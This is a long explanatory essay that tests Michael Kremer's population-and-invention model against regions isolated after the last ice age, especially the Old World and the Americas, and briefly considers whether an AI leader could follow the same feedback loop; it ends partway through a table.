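# Population, isolation and technology: what regions cut off after the last ice age suggest about an AI leader

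## Why a larger isolated population might invent faster

Rising seas had kept five regions of the world almost entirely apart since the end of the last ice age. In 1500, a few years after Columbus first crossed the Atlantic, their order by technology was the same as their order by land area. The Old World of Africa, Asia and Europe had the most advanced technology. The Americas came second, with farming, cities and the elaborate calendars of the Aztecs and Maya. The people of mainland Australia lived by hunting and gathering, and those of Tasmania, the large island to the south, had fewer kinds of tool. Nobody lived on nearby Flinders Island, whose last inhabitants had died out thousands of years earlier.

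The economist Michael Kremer, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), treated this match as the result of a natural experiment, in which an accident of geography sorted people into separate groups much as a researcher might have done. The inference from it runs as follows:

1. More people produce more inventions, so technology improves faster where the population is larger.
2. Better technology feeds more people, so invention enlarges the population, and the larger population invents faster again.
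3. Where regions cannot learn from one another, the region that starts out larger pulls away, and the gap keeps widening.
4. A leading AI developer or country could follow the same loop, with AI systems in place of people, if it spends its output on chips and runs more copies of its models.

Kremer made the historical argument. The extension to AI came later and depends on how good the analogy is.

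The argument is only about population size and contact. It assumes that people everywhere were equally able, so one Tasmanian was as likely to invent something as one European. But Tasmania had very few people, and they had nobody else to learn from.

### Ideas and potential inventors

Economists call ideas nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. For example, oral rehydration therapy treats children with severe diarrhoea by giving them water with a little sugar and a few salts in the right proportions. One packet of the salts treats only one child, but the recipe can treat any number of children, and somebody had to work it out only once. The growth economist Charles Jones (2019) uses this example in *Paul Romer* to explain the work for which Romer shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics.

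In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) took nonrivalry as the defining property of technology. Working out a new set of instructions has a fixed cost, but people can then follow them repeatedly at no further cost. A society therefore doesn't have to divide its ideas among its members, so if twice as many people produce twice as many ideas, everyone can use all of them.

The idea that more people produce more new ideas is old. William Petty wrote in 1682 that an ingenious and curious man is more likely to be found among 4 million people than among 400. Julian Simon quotes Petty in *Population's Effects on Technology and Productivity*, a chapter of his book *The Ultimate Resource*, and adds that much technological advance comes from people without much education or pay, such as a supermarket clerk who finds a quicker way to wrap meat. This matters for prehistory, when no society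 had a research profession and every adult was a potential inventor. In *Population and Economic Growth* (1967), the economist Simon Kuznets reasoned that more people means more creators of knowledge as well as more producers of goods, and challenged those who feared population growth to explain why larger numbers should then achieve less than smaller numbers had. But he thought rapid population growth might well hold back income per person in the poor countries of his day.

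Economists use the term "scale effect" for the claim that more people, or more researchers, produce faster technological change, other things equal. Ester Boserup made a different argument in 1965, that crowding forces people to adopt new techniques. Kremer objected that if Boserup were right, people should have tried less hard to invent as they grew richer, but for most of history incomes and the pace of invention rose together.

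The obvious difficulty is that China and India were the two most populous countries but did not lead the world. Simon attributed this to institutions, following David Hume, who thought that a Europe of small competing states gave people more freedom to experiment than a single empire could. Kremer pointed to income, since extra people on the same land make everyone poorer, and poorer people may have less chance to invent. But this effect has to be very strong to outweigh the advantage of having more potential inventors. If landowners receive a third of output, which Kremer considered a generous estimate, extra people slow invention only when each person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. And over the long run populations grew because technology had improved, so the extra people did not make their societies poorer.

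Romer's work supports this argument less directly than the usual summary suggests. In his model, a country's growth rate rises with its total human capital, meaning the trained skills of its people, and adding unskilled workers has no effect. He concluded that a large population is not enough to produce growth. This distinction may not matter much for the regions of 1500, as long as foragers and early farmers everywhere had roughly similar amounts of skill per head. Still, Romer's paper supports nonrivalry more directly than it supports using population size to explain growth.

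### From invention to population, until the birth rate fell

The second step of the argument needs a theory of population, and Kremer took his from Thomas Malthus, whose *Essay on Population* first appeared in 1798. A Malthusian population grows when income per person is above some fixed level and shrinks when it is below. Because land is limited, each extra worker adds less food than the one before, so population growth eventually pushes income back down to the fixed level. That level can be above bare survival, and it can differ between societies.

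An invention such as farming raises what the land yields. Income rises for a while, more children survive, and the population grows until income falls back to where it started. The lasting effect is a larger population. If land's share of output is one third, doubling the level of technology eventually makes the population eight times as large. In Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, David Roodman says that for most of human history, better ways to grow wheat or raise sheep increased the population but barely changed living standards.

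From the late nineteenth century this stopped being true in the richest countries. As output rose, people had fewer children, a change demographers call the demographic transition. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) dates the break to about 1880, though any single date is a convention. In the introduction to *Demographic and Economic Change in Developed Countries*, the demographer Ansley Coale (1960) reported that every area to reach an advanced stage of industrialisation before the 1930s had gone through a long and almost unbroken fall in fertility. In northern and western Europe the fall had lasted at least forty years, and in some countries more than a century. The old link did not return when births recovered. US fertility fell steeply in the prosperous 1920s and then rose for two decades from the late 1930s, and Coale did not think prosperity could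 explain the rise.

Kremer's fuller model gives a reason why the loop would end in this way. Populations take time to grow, so as invention speeds up, population falls behind technology and income per person slowly rises. Past a certain income, further gains lead to smaller families, partly because higher wages make a parent's time more expensive and partly because parents spend more on schooling. The feedback from technology to population thus creates the wealth that eventually ends it. Davidson points out that growth did stop accelerating. After speeding up for centuries, growth in output per person in the leading economies had stayed at about 2 percent a year since 1900.

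AI might restore the link between higher output and a larger research workforce, because the owner of an AI system can spend revenue on chips to run more copies of it. Davidson describes a loop in which more ideas lead to more output, more output to more AI systems, and more AI systems to more ideas, provided that AI can substitute very effectively for people in both research and production.

### The research equation

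Whether a lead widens or levels off depends on how invention responds to the number of inventors and to what people already know. Kremer, building on a proposal by Jones, wrote both responses into one equation. The increase in technology per unit of time equals the productivity of each inventor, multiplied by the number of inventors raised to one power and by existing technology raised to another:

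dA/dt = g × P^λ × A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, P is the number of potential inventors and g is their productivity, which the argument takes to be the same in every region. (Kremer writes Ψ where the equation above has λ.)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how inventive output changes with the number of people inventing at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of inventors doubles their output. If it is below 1, output less than doubles because inventors partly duplicate each other's work. λ could also exceed 1, since larger populations allow more specialisation and more conversation between clever people. Kuznets pointed to the concentration of invention in cities as a sign of this.

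The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing technology affects further invention. If φ is 1, a constant number of inventors keeps technology growing at a constant percentage rate, while if it is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last. Modern evidence favours a value below 1. Davidson notes that the number of researchers grew exponentially for some eighty years while income per person grew only at a constant rate. Kremer ruled out values above 1 because growth would then keep accelerating even with a constant population. Growth in income per person did rise from about 0.5 to 2 percent a year over the nineteenth century, but it did not keep rising at that pace in the twentieth.

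In Kremer's simplest version, both exponents equal 1, so the percentage growth of a Malthusian population is proportional to its size. Suppose two isolated regions start with the same technology and population density, but one is ten times as large. If the small region's population initially grows by 0.01 percent a year, the large region's grows by 0.1 percent. After 500 years, the large population has doubled and the small one has grown by about 5 percent, so the ratio between them has risen from 10 to 19. After 750 years, it is 37. The large population approaches infinity shortly before year 1,000, which is absurd, but Kremer replies that the demographic transition would intervene first.

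The value of φ matters less than one might expect, provided that the workforce grows with output. If φ is 0, so that existing technology doesn't help inventors at all, a Malthusian population that becomes eight times as large still grows about four times as fast in percentage terms, and the larger region still pulls further ahead. The ratio between the regions keeps growing as long as λ is greater than (1 − φ) times land's share of output, which is an easy condition to meet when that share is a third or less.

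The result changes without the feedback. If the two populations are fixed at ten to one, with λ at 1 and φ at 0, the larger region's technology approaches ten times the smaller region's and stays there. For any φ below 1, a larger workforce alone therefore gives only a limited lead. For the ratio to keep growing, the workforce's output must increase the size of the workforce.

### Why isolation matters

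This does not imply that large countries today should be more advanced than small ones. Kremer's example is Belgium and Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Belgium has far fewer people, but it is rich because it has the skills and institutions to use technology invented in other countries, and it can draw on at least as many inventors as Zaire can. The relevant measure is each country's effective population, the people who actually learn from one another, which for both countries is most of the world.

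Kremer adds that this holds even if techniques take an arbitrarily long time to spread. Even if a follower adopts every technique a century late, its own size need not determine how fast it advances. Kremer is right about the pace of change, but the gap a fixed delay produces depends on how fast the leader improves. If the leader's technology improves by 2 percent a year, a thirty-year delay leaves the leader with 1.8 times the follower's technology. At 10 percent a year, the same delay leaves the leader with about 17 times as much.

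Romer makes a related comparison between two identical economies. In isolation, each grows at a rate set by its own human capital. If they had always been fully integrated, each would draw on twice as much human capital, a larger fraction of it would go into research, and both would grow faster. As evidence that access matters, Romer cites the economic historian Kenneth Sokoloff, who found that patenting in the early nineteenth-century United States rose sharply in counties that gained a canal or a navigable river. That fits the theory, but a canal gives inventors a larger market as well as news of other people's inventions, and the two effects are hard to separate.

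To see the effect of a region's own population size, we need regions that could not copy from each other, even slowly. The human record has very few such cases.

### How the seas cut the regions apart

During the ice age, ice sheets held so much water that sea level was far lower than it is now. Dry land joined Siberia to Alaska, and people could walk from mainland Australia to Tasmania and Flinders Island. When the ice melted, the sea covered these routes. The historian Trevor Getz, in *The Four World Zones*, describes the loss of the land bridge to the Americas and the flooding of much of the land between Southeast Asia and Australasia.

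Kremer uses a single round date for the separation, about 10,000 BC. He acknowledges that the land bridges flooded at different times, and that Flinders Island was probably cut off later, around 8,700 years ago. On his dating, the larger regions had been apart for about 11,500 years by AD 1500, more than twice the age of the oldest writing.

The separation was not perfect. Kremer says the floods nearly eliminated contact between the regions, but Vikings reached the Americas, and Getz thinks Polynesian sailors probably traded to some degree with people on all three large landmasses. Many people within the same region also had little or no contact. People in southern Africa had hardly any connection with people in Siberia, and people in the Andes probably knew nothing of people in the Arctic. Land area is therefore only a rough measure of how many people could learn from each other, and it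 probably overstates that number most for the largest regions.

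## Kremer's comparison of five regions separated by rising seas

Kremer wanted to explain how much the regions differed in population density, as well as how they ranked. Based on the idea that people in a larger region invent faster, his simplest model predicts exactly how much more crowded the Old World should have been than the Americas by 1500, and the Americas than Australia. It puts the regions in the right order, but it makes the gap between the Old World and the Americas more than six times too wide.

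### From land area to population density

The model begins with what a region can produce:

Y = A × P^α × T^(1−α)

Y is output and T is the area of land, which is fixed. The exponent α (alpha) measures how much output rises when more people work the same land. Kremer usually sets it at two thirds, so 10 percent more people produce between 6 and 7 percent more food. The remaining third is land's share.

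Dividing output by population gives income per person, which depends only on technology and on population density, d = P/T. Since Malthusian income always returns to the same level, long-run density depends only on technology:

d is proportional to A^(1/(1−α))

If α is two thirds, the exponent is 3. Each 1 percent increase in population lowers income per person by a third of a percent, so the population has to grow by about 3 percent to offset the income gain from a 1 percent improvement in technology.

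Next comes invention. With λ and φ both at 1, technology grows at the rate g × P. Population then grows three times as fast as technology, or 1/(1−α) times as fast in general. If k stands for g/(1−α), the result is:

growth rate of P = k × P

The solution of this equation is easiest to follow in terms of land per person, which is 1/d. Land per person shrinks by the same amount every year, and the amount is proportional to the region's area:

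1/d after t years = 1/d at the start − k × T × t

When land per person falls by a fixed amount each year, the loss makes little difference while each person has 30 square kilometres, but an enormous difference once each has only one. So density hardly changes for thousands of years and then shoots up. A region with twice the area reaches that point in half the time.

### The regions in 1500

Kremer took most of his population figures from an atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and the Tasmanian figure from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

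| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 (million) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.43 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.69 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012 to 0.005 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.00068 | 0 | 0 |

(His own table has 0.0068 for Flinders Island, ten times the 680 square kilometres in his text.)

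The figure for the Americas is at the low end of published estimates. Higher estimates would not change the ranking, as Kremer points out, but they would change the size of the gap. Tasmania may have been at least as densely populated as the mainland. But Kremer argues that it probably had fewer people per unit of usable land, because more than half of Australia is desert, while most of Tasmania has a fairly good climate.

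This table uses population density as a proxy for technology, because no single number measures how advanced a society was. In the model, the ratio of two regions' technology is the cube root of the ratio of their densities. The Old World was about 13.5 times as densely populated as the Americas, which implies technology about 2.4 times as good. But the conversion assumes that land was equally fertile everywhere and that population stopped growing at the same income in every region.

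### Fitting the model to the Old World

To get predictions, Kremer makes what he calls "heroic assumptions". He assumes that the regions had all been separated for 11,500 years, that land was equally good everywhere, and that every region started with 0.0307 people per square kilometre, the world average when perhaps 4 million people were alive. That leaves one unknown, k, and he picks the value that makes the prediction for the Old World correct.

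A density of 0.0307 means 32.5 square kilometres per person. By 1500, people in the Old World had 0.2 square kilometres each, a fall of 32.3. This requires k to be 0.0335 per billion people, so a population of a billion would grow by 3.35 percent a year.

The Americas have 46 percent of the Old World's area, so land per person there should have fallen by 46 percent as much as in the Old World, or 14.8 square kilometres. That leaves 17.7 square kilometres per person, a density of 0.056 people per square kilometre. In Australia the predicted fall is 3 square kilometres, which gives a density of 0.034. In Tasmania it is 0.03 square kilometres, and density stays at 0.031.

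The model predicts almost no growth in Australia and Tasmania over 11,500 years, and Kremer counts it in the model's favour that the observed densities are close to the starting value. He also notes that area should matter much more among large regions than among small ones. Australia has over 100 times Tasmania's area but a similar density, while the Old World has 11 times Australia's area and over 150 times its density.

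However, a model that predicts so little growth in both places can explain only a small difference between them. Converted into technology, its predictions put Australia about 3 percent ahead of Tasmania. If Tasmanians really had a much smaller toolkit, most of the difference must have come from something other than slower invention, such as the loss of skills their ancestors had.

The model's serious failure is in the Americas, where it predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre against an observed 0.36. It predicts that the Old World would be 86 times as densely populated as the Americas, but the observed ratio is 13.5. The simplest version of the theory therefore greatly overstates how far the two regions diverged.

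The fitted model also gets the timing wrong. It puts the Old World's population at only 19 million in AD 1, when the estimates Kremer uses put the whole world's at 170 million. The modeled population then has to grow twentyfold to reach the right figure for 1500. By then it is growing at 1.4 percent a year, while the world's actual rate over the next century was about 0.25 percent. The modeled population becomes infinite around 1573. The demographic transition cannot explain this error, because it began centuries later.

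Kremer offers several explanations for the misfit:

- The population of 10,000 BC may have been larger than 4 million. With 10 million, the prediction for the Americas rises to 0.14.
- Sub-Saharan Africa had very little contact across the Sahara and perhaps should not count as part of the Old World. If it is a separate region, and the starting population is 10 million, the prediction is about 0.2.
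- Land quality and dates of separation differed. Australia's density in 1500 was below the assumed starting density, so it probably began with fewer people per square kilometre.
- New techniques took time to spread within each region, but the model has everyone learning them at once.
- The research equation may be too simple. Farming in the Americas may have been one of a group of inventions that made each other easier, which would mean a high φ for a while.

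The first two adjustments are reasonable, and together they remove about half of the shortfall. But Kremer made them after seeing that the theory did not fit the American figure, and there are nearly as many possible adjustments as regions. Bringing the theory closer to the figure in this way supports it less than predicting the figure would have.

### How unlikely is the ranking?

Kremer calculates that if technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance that the four inhabited regions would rank in the same order by technology as by land area would be 1 in 24, because four regions can be ordered in 24 ways. Adding Flinders Island in last place lowers the chance to 1 in 120.

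These odds overstate the evidence because they treat the regions as independent. Mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island were once a single landmass, so their people began with much the same tools, plants and animals. Whatever kept the mainland from farming could also have kept the islands from it. Counting them as one region leaves three regions in total, and the chance of getting the right order by luck is then 1 in 6.

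The order of Australia and Tasmania also depends on the measure. They are tied by density, given how uncertain the Tasmanian population is, but Kremer ranks Tasmania lower because its people lacked many mainland tools. Without that comparison, the remaining result is that the Old World ranks first and the Americas second, which would happen by chance 1 time in 12.

Even very long odds against this ranking arising by chance would rule out only chance as an explanation. Larger regions also tend to have more varied climates, more wild species worth domesticating and more places like the Nile valley. Any of these could produce the same ranking even if population had no effect on invention. The ranking does count against the idea that technology improved at the same pace everywhere regardless of geography, which was the alternative Kremer had in mind.

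### A direct measure of technology

Comparing technology itself would be better. In *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?* (2010), Comin, Easterly and Gong recorded which of 24 technologies people used in 1500, before Europeans brought their own, within the borders of each of more than 100 modern countries. The list includes iron, steel, the wheel, paper, books, firearms and ocean-going ships. They scored farming separately, from hunting and gathering at the bottom to the plough at the top. Each country's index is its average score across five sectors, from 0 to 1.

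| Continent | Average index in 1500 | Lowest country | Highest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 0.86 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Asia | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| Africa | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| America | 0.14 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Oceania | 0.12 | 0 | 0.13 |

This is the order that Kremer's argument requires. Europe and Asia lead the Americas by a wide margin. The Americas lead Oceania by only 0.02 on average, but Australia is just one of the nine countries in Oceania's average. A country whose people farmed by hand and had none of the other technologies scores 0.13, and Oceania's average matches eight such countries and one country of foragers with a score of zero. Australia is almost certainly the country with the zero, which puts it clearly below the Aztecs and Incas. The index has no entry for Tasmania or Flinders Island, so it can test only the top three places in the ranking.

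There are two reasons to be careful with this index. Comin and colleagues scored each country by its most advanced culture, and they warn that this favours large territories, because a bigger area contains more cultures to choose from. The index also consists largely of things that people in Europe and Asia had. It counts cavalry and horse-drawn vehicles, for example, but not Maya astronomy or Inca roads. A list that included more achievements from the Americas would probably show a smaller gap.

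The index also shows large technological differences within the Old World, which Kremer's model treats as sharing one technology. Its African countries averaged less than half the score of its Asian ones, and some scored lower than the highest-scoring country in the Americas.

### The dispute over world population

Kremer's second test uses the world as a whole. If population grows at the rate k × P, world population should have grown faster as it became larger. He compared population size with growth rate over 37 periods from one million BC to 1990. Growth was about half a percentage point a year faster for each extra billion people, and population size accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. World population grew by 0.037 percent a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and by 0.073 percent a year between AD 1 and 1600.

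This supports the general idea but fits poorly with the regional comparison, because the value of k in the world data is less than a sixth of the value needed for the Old World. Kremer attributes part of the difference to treating the whole world as one population, which increases the number of potential inventors.

A more basic problem is that nobody counted most of these people. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. McEvedy and Jones admitted to some guesswork: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Garfinkel found almost no evidence that growth sped up steadily before the industrial revolution. A one-off change in the centuries around that revolution fits the evidence at least as well as steady acceleration.

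In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the population figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too poor to rely on. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have increased it 13,000-fold. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold increase, which is quite possible. Most of the evidence for acceleration in this period would then disappear.

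Christiano still thought acceleration more likely, because it is clear in the more reliable data since 1500 and because a single accelerating trend needs fewer assumptions than separate growth rates for foragers, farmers and industrial societies. Garfinkel answered that these societies grew for different reasons. Farming populations grew as they cleared land, acquired draft animals and adopted crops from elsewhere, and potatoes and maize from the Americas caused much of the surge after 1500. A single equation in which invention drives all growth might therefore be wrong, even though it is simpler.

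Roodman's study for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) tests the single trend more carefully. He modeled world output since 10,000 BC, with growth that tends to speed up as the economy gets larger and random shocks that can delay or hasten the acceleration. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. But when he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and growth remained surprisingly fast until 1913. He took this as a strong sign that the nineteenth century broke with the past. His work cannot settle Garfinkel's complaint about the data, because estimates of output before 1800 are mostly estimates of population multiplied by a subsistence income.

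Garfinkel's criticism of the early figures seems right, and it removes most of the support that world population gave to Kremer's model for the period before 1500. It weakens the regional comparison much less, because the Old World's population only had to grow faster than the American one for the Old World to pull ahead, and neither growth rate had to increase over time.

### If each new idea is harder to find

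Garfinkel also objected that Kremer's model may no longer predict accelerating growth when more recent data is used for one key parameter. This objection would apply even if the population figures were perfect.

That parameter is φ, the exponent on existing technology. In the full research equation, technology grows at the rate g × P^λ × A^(φ−1). A Malthusian population is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), and substituting this for P shows that the growth rate of technology varies with A to the power

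λ/(1−α) + φ − 1

With α at two thirds and λ at 1, this is 2 + φ. As technology improves, growth speeds up if φ is above −2 and slows down if φ is below −2. At −2, growth is steady because the larger population exactly offsets the greater difficulty of finding new ideas.

A well-known estimate of φ is even lower than −2. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) compared US research spending with productivity growth. They divided spending by the earnings of highly educated workers to get an effective number of researchers, which had risen 23-fold since the 1930s. Productivity growth had not risen. Growth per researcher therefore fell by about 5.3 percent a year while productivity rose by about 1.5 percent a year. From these figures they calculated that each 1 percent improvement in technology makes the next one about 3.4 percent harder to achieve. In the notation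 used here, φ is 1 − 3.4, or −2.4.

At that value, the acceleration disappears. Kremer got a φ of 0.4 partly because he assumed that the number of inventors in modern economies had grown only as fast as their populations, at 1 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort, which grew at more than 4 percent a year. Research effort is the better measure for modern economies, where most people are not inventors. A lower λ would not restore the acceleration, because the same data would then imply a φ closer to 1, and the two changes would roughly cancel.

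Land's share of output matters more. With φ at −2.4, growth slows down only if land's share is above about 29 percent. Kremer's estimate of one third was generous, and he also considered a version in which land's share is one tenth and tools and buildings are a further input. In that version, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports 10 percent more people, and growth accelerates strongly even with Bloom and colleagues' estimate. The objection therefore depends on land's share in economies that left no accounts, which is uncertain. That share was probably higher among foragers, who could do little to increase the supply of wild food.

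It is also doubtful that a figure from American research since 1930 applies to Stone Age toolmakers. Even among modern industries, the same method gives very different values of φ, such as 0.8 for computer chips and about −6 for one measure of corn yields. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, also dispute what the national figure means. Using records of all US firms with employees, they found that patents per dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017, and that the link between a firm's patents and its growth did not weaken. In their account, growth slowed for other reasons, which could include regulation or changes in competition. If so, part of the apparent difficulty of finding ideas is specific to the modern American economy and is weak evidence about invention in general. Patents cover only some ideas, though, and they may have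 become easier to obtain while the more important ideas became harder to find.

Suppose the low estimate of φ is right all the same. The regions would still have diverged. Refitting the model to the Old World's density in 1500 with different values of φ, and keeping λ at 1 and α at two thirds, gives these densities:

| | Americas | Australia | Tasmania | Old World density divided by American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
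| Observed | 0.36 | 0.026 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 13.5 |
| φ = 1 (Kremer's simplest model) | 0.056 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 86 |
| φ = 0 | 0.074 | 0.035 | 0.031 | 66 |
| φ = −2 | 0.31 | 0.049 | 0.031 | 16 |
| φ = −2.4 | 0.48 | 0.058 | 0.031 | 10 |

Low values of φ fit the Americas far better than Kremer's own model does. With φ at −2, each region grows at a steady rate proportional to its area, and the Old World reaches about 210 million people in AD 1, much closer to the usual estimates than 19 million. The predictions for Australia are worse, at about twice the observed density, but the desert could account for that. Three regions are far too few to establish φ, and a larger estimate of the American population would favour an even lower value.

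With φ at −2, the ratio of population density in the Old World to that in the Americas grows without limit, even though neither region's growth ever speeds up. With φ at −2.4, the ratio approaches a limit of about 350. The actual ratio had reached only 10 by 1500, and without Columbus it would have kept rising for thousands of years.

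## The Old World and the Americas

The comparison between the Old World and the Americas is the most important in Kremer's argument. Both regions were large, and people in each independently invented farming, cities and states. The theory predicts a difference in how fast technology advanced in these two regions, whereas in the smaller regions it predicts so little change by 1500 that there is not much to test.

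The Old World and the Americas had very little contact for more than 10,000 years. The archaeologist Chris Scarre reviews the evidence in a chapter of UNESCO's *Human Origin Sites and the World Heritage Convention in the Americas* (2015). Native Americans domesticated only local species, apart from the dog, which the first settlers brought from Asia, and the bottle gourd, which drifted across the Atlantic from Africa. Sweet potatoes reached Polynesia some centuries before Europeans did, perhaps with Polynesian sailors who had landed in South America. Around AD 1000 Norse sailors kept a base in Newfoundland for a few years. Neither contact had lasting effects or brought the diseases that killed so many people after 1492.

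### Two timelines

| Development | Old World | Americas | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First crops | about 8000 BC (wheat, barley) | about 8000 BC (squash) | none clear |
| First staple grain | about 8000 BC (wheat, barley) | 7000 to 5000 BC (maize) | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Copper smelting | about 5000 BC | about 700 BC | 4,300 |
| Cities | about 3500 BC | 500 to 1 BC | 3,000 to 3,500 |
| Wheeled vehicles | about 3500 BC | never (only wheeled toys) | at least 5,000 |
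| Writing | about 3200 BC | 900 to 500 BC | 2,300 to 2,700 |
| Bronze | about 3000 BC | AD 600 to 900 | 3,600 to 3,900 |
| Iron in common use | about 1200 BC | never | at least 2,700 |

The dates for farming and cities follow the UNESCO chapter. The others are rounded textbook dates, and archaeologists disagree by centuries about several of them. The date for American cities depends on what counts as a city. Some archaeologists would include Caral, a large settlement with stone platforms built on the Peruvian coast in the third millennium BC. Including it would cut the lag to about 1,000 years.

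The Old World and the Americas started farming at about the same time, but the first American crops supplied little food. People may have grown squash and bottle gourds mainly as water containers, and maize took thousands of years to become a staple. In southwest Asia the first crops included cereals that could feed a village, and the largest settlements there grew from 0.2 hectares in the tenth millennium BC to more than 10 hectares in the seventh.

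After that, events followed roughly the same order in both regions. One difference is that Old World smiths were smelting copper long before there were cities, while in the Americas smelting and cities appeared within a few centuries of each other. Another is that writing developed in Mexico but metalworking developed in the Andes, where the Incas ran their empire without a script.

In Kremer's model, if two regions start with the same technology and equally good land, the time each needs to reach a given level of technology is inversely proportional to its area raised to the power λ, whatever the value of φ. The Old World has 2.2 times the land of the Americas, so with λ at 1, the Americas should have taken 2.2 times as long to reach every stage.

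Counting from 10,000 BC, the Old World took about 6,500 years to build cities and the Americas a little under 10,000, which is 1.5 times as long. The ratio is about 1.4 for writing, 1.5 for bronze and 1.9 for copper smelting. Counting from the first crops instead gives ratios between 1.5 and 2.4. So the Americas were slower by roughly the predicted amount, and by somewhat less on most measures. If λ is one half, meaning that doubling the number of inventors raises their output by about 40 percent, the predicted ratio is 1.5. At that ratio the Americas would have had iron around AD 3200, so its absence in 1500 needs no special explanation.

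This is fairly good evidence for the scale argument. But any lasting advantage that made the Old World develop 1.5 to 2 times as fast would produce the same dates, even if it had nothing to do with the number of inventors.

### How many people lived in the Americas

Nobody counted the people of the Americas before European diseases arrived. The Spanish reached Mexico in 1519 and took their first comprehensive census there in 1568, when epidemics had already killed a large part of the population. Scholars have estimated the earlier population from tribute records, army sizes, house counts and the amount of food the land could produce. Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, gathered 119 such estimates for seven regions, added them up in every possible combination, and arrived at 60.5 million people in 1492. Half of the combinations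 fell between 44.8 and 78.2 million. They estimate that about 90 percent of these people had died a century later.

That range reflects scholars' disagreement and probably understates the uncertainty. Koch and colleagues gave every study equal weight, whatever its quality, and in most combinations of regional estimates, low figures offset high ones. If the low estimates are right for every region, the total is only about 12 million, close to the 14 million that Kremer used. But many of the low estimates treat colonial censuses as counts of the population before the epidemics, which is hard to defend, so the middle of the range seems a better guess than Kremer's figure.

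Using the same land areas and the same Old World population as before, the density ratio changes as follows:

| American population (million) | People per km² | Old World density divided by American | Implied technology ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (Kremer) | 0.36 | 13.5 | 2.4 |
| 44.8 | 1.17 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 60.5 (Koch and colleagues) | 1.57 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 78.2 | 2.03 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 112 (the highest well-known estimate) | 2.91 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

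The Old World still easily ranks above the Americas, which would have needed about 186 million people to match its density. But the higher figure weakens the rest of the argument. Kremer's simplest model predicts a total of about 2 million, which is now too low by a factor of 28 instead of six.

It also weakens the claim that the gap was compounding. With λ at 1, a density ratio of 3.1 requires a φ of about −4, so each 1 percent improvement in technology makes the next about 5 percent harder. At that value the ratio can never exceed 3.2, so the two regions had almost finished diverging by 1500. Other combinations also fit, such as λ at one half and φ at −1.1, with which the ratio would eventually have reached about 7. But none of these is close to the runaway growth of the simplest model.

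If density tracks technology, two regions with the same density should have similar tools. If the Americas had 14 million people in 1500, they were about as densely populated as the Old World shortly after 2000 BC, on the estimates Kremer uses. The technology matches well, since the Old World then had cities, writing and bronze but little iron. If the Americas had 60 million people, they match the Old World of about 200 BC, which had used iron for a thousand years and had cavalry, carts and ploughs. In that case, either American farming was far more advanced than American metalworking, or the early Old World figures are wrong, which is quite possible.

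It would not be surprising if the Aztec and Inca farmers were ahead, since maize and potatoes are very productive crops and they used irrigation and terraces to get more from them. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* (Dow and Reed, 2008) points out that population density can reveal only those inventions that produce more food or open up new land. Population density is therefore a poor guide to technologies such as ships, steel or writing.

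### Later settlement and a change of climate

People reached the Americas perhaps 17,000 years ago, much later than they reached Asia, so they had less time to learn about the local plants. At Ohalo II, a site by the Sea of Galilee, people were already gathering wild wheat and barley systematically 23,000 years ago, more than 10,000 years before anyone farmed them.

The Americas' late start does not seem to have mattered much. The first American crops are about as old as the first Asian ones, while the main crops of sub-Saharan Africa, where people had lived longest, came much later. A late start also makes Kremer's model fit the evidence less well, because if the Americas had fewer people per square kilometre than the Old World in 10,000 BC, the model predicts an even smaller American population in 1500.

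The near-simultaneous start of farming probably has more to do with climate. Until about 11,600 years ago, the climate swung sharply between colder and warmer periods. Dow and Reed reviewed archaeological studies from Europe, Peru, Australia and elsewhere, and concluded that before farming, population density followed the climate, with at most a faint effect from technology. In their model, a better climate first lets the population grow. The larger population then turns to foods it had ignored and gets better at harvesting them with practice. A stable, warmer climate arrived everywhere at once, so it could have set off farming in regions that had no contact with each other.

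This counts against a simple version of the scale argument, in which the larger population should have domesticated plants much earlier. But it does not explain the gap that opened afterwards, when both regions had the better climate.

### Animals, seeds and extinct mammals

The best-known rival to Kremer's explanation is the biogeographer Jared Diamond's argument that Eurasians had better wild species to start with (*Why Did Human History Unfold Differently On Different Continents*, 1997). A large mammal can be domesticated only if it eats food that people can supply, grows fast, breeds in captivity, stays calm in a pen and accepts a human as the leader of the herd, and very few species meet all these conditions. The Americas had only the wild ancestors of the llama and alpaca, while Eurasia had those of sheep, goats, cattle, pigs and horses, among others.

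Riahi (2023), in *Macroevolutionary Origins of Comparative Development*, compiled the figures by country:

| | Domesticable large mammals, average per country | Large-seeded wild grasses, average per country | Places where people domesticated species independently |
|---|---|---|---|
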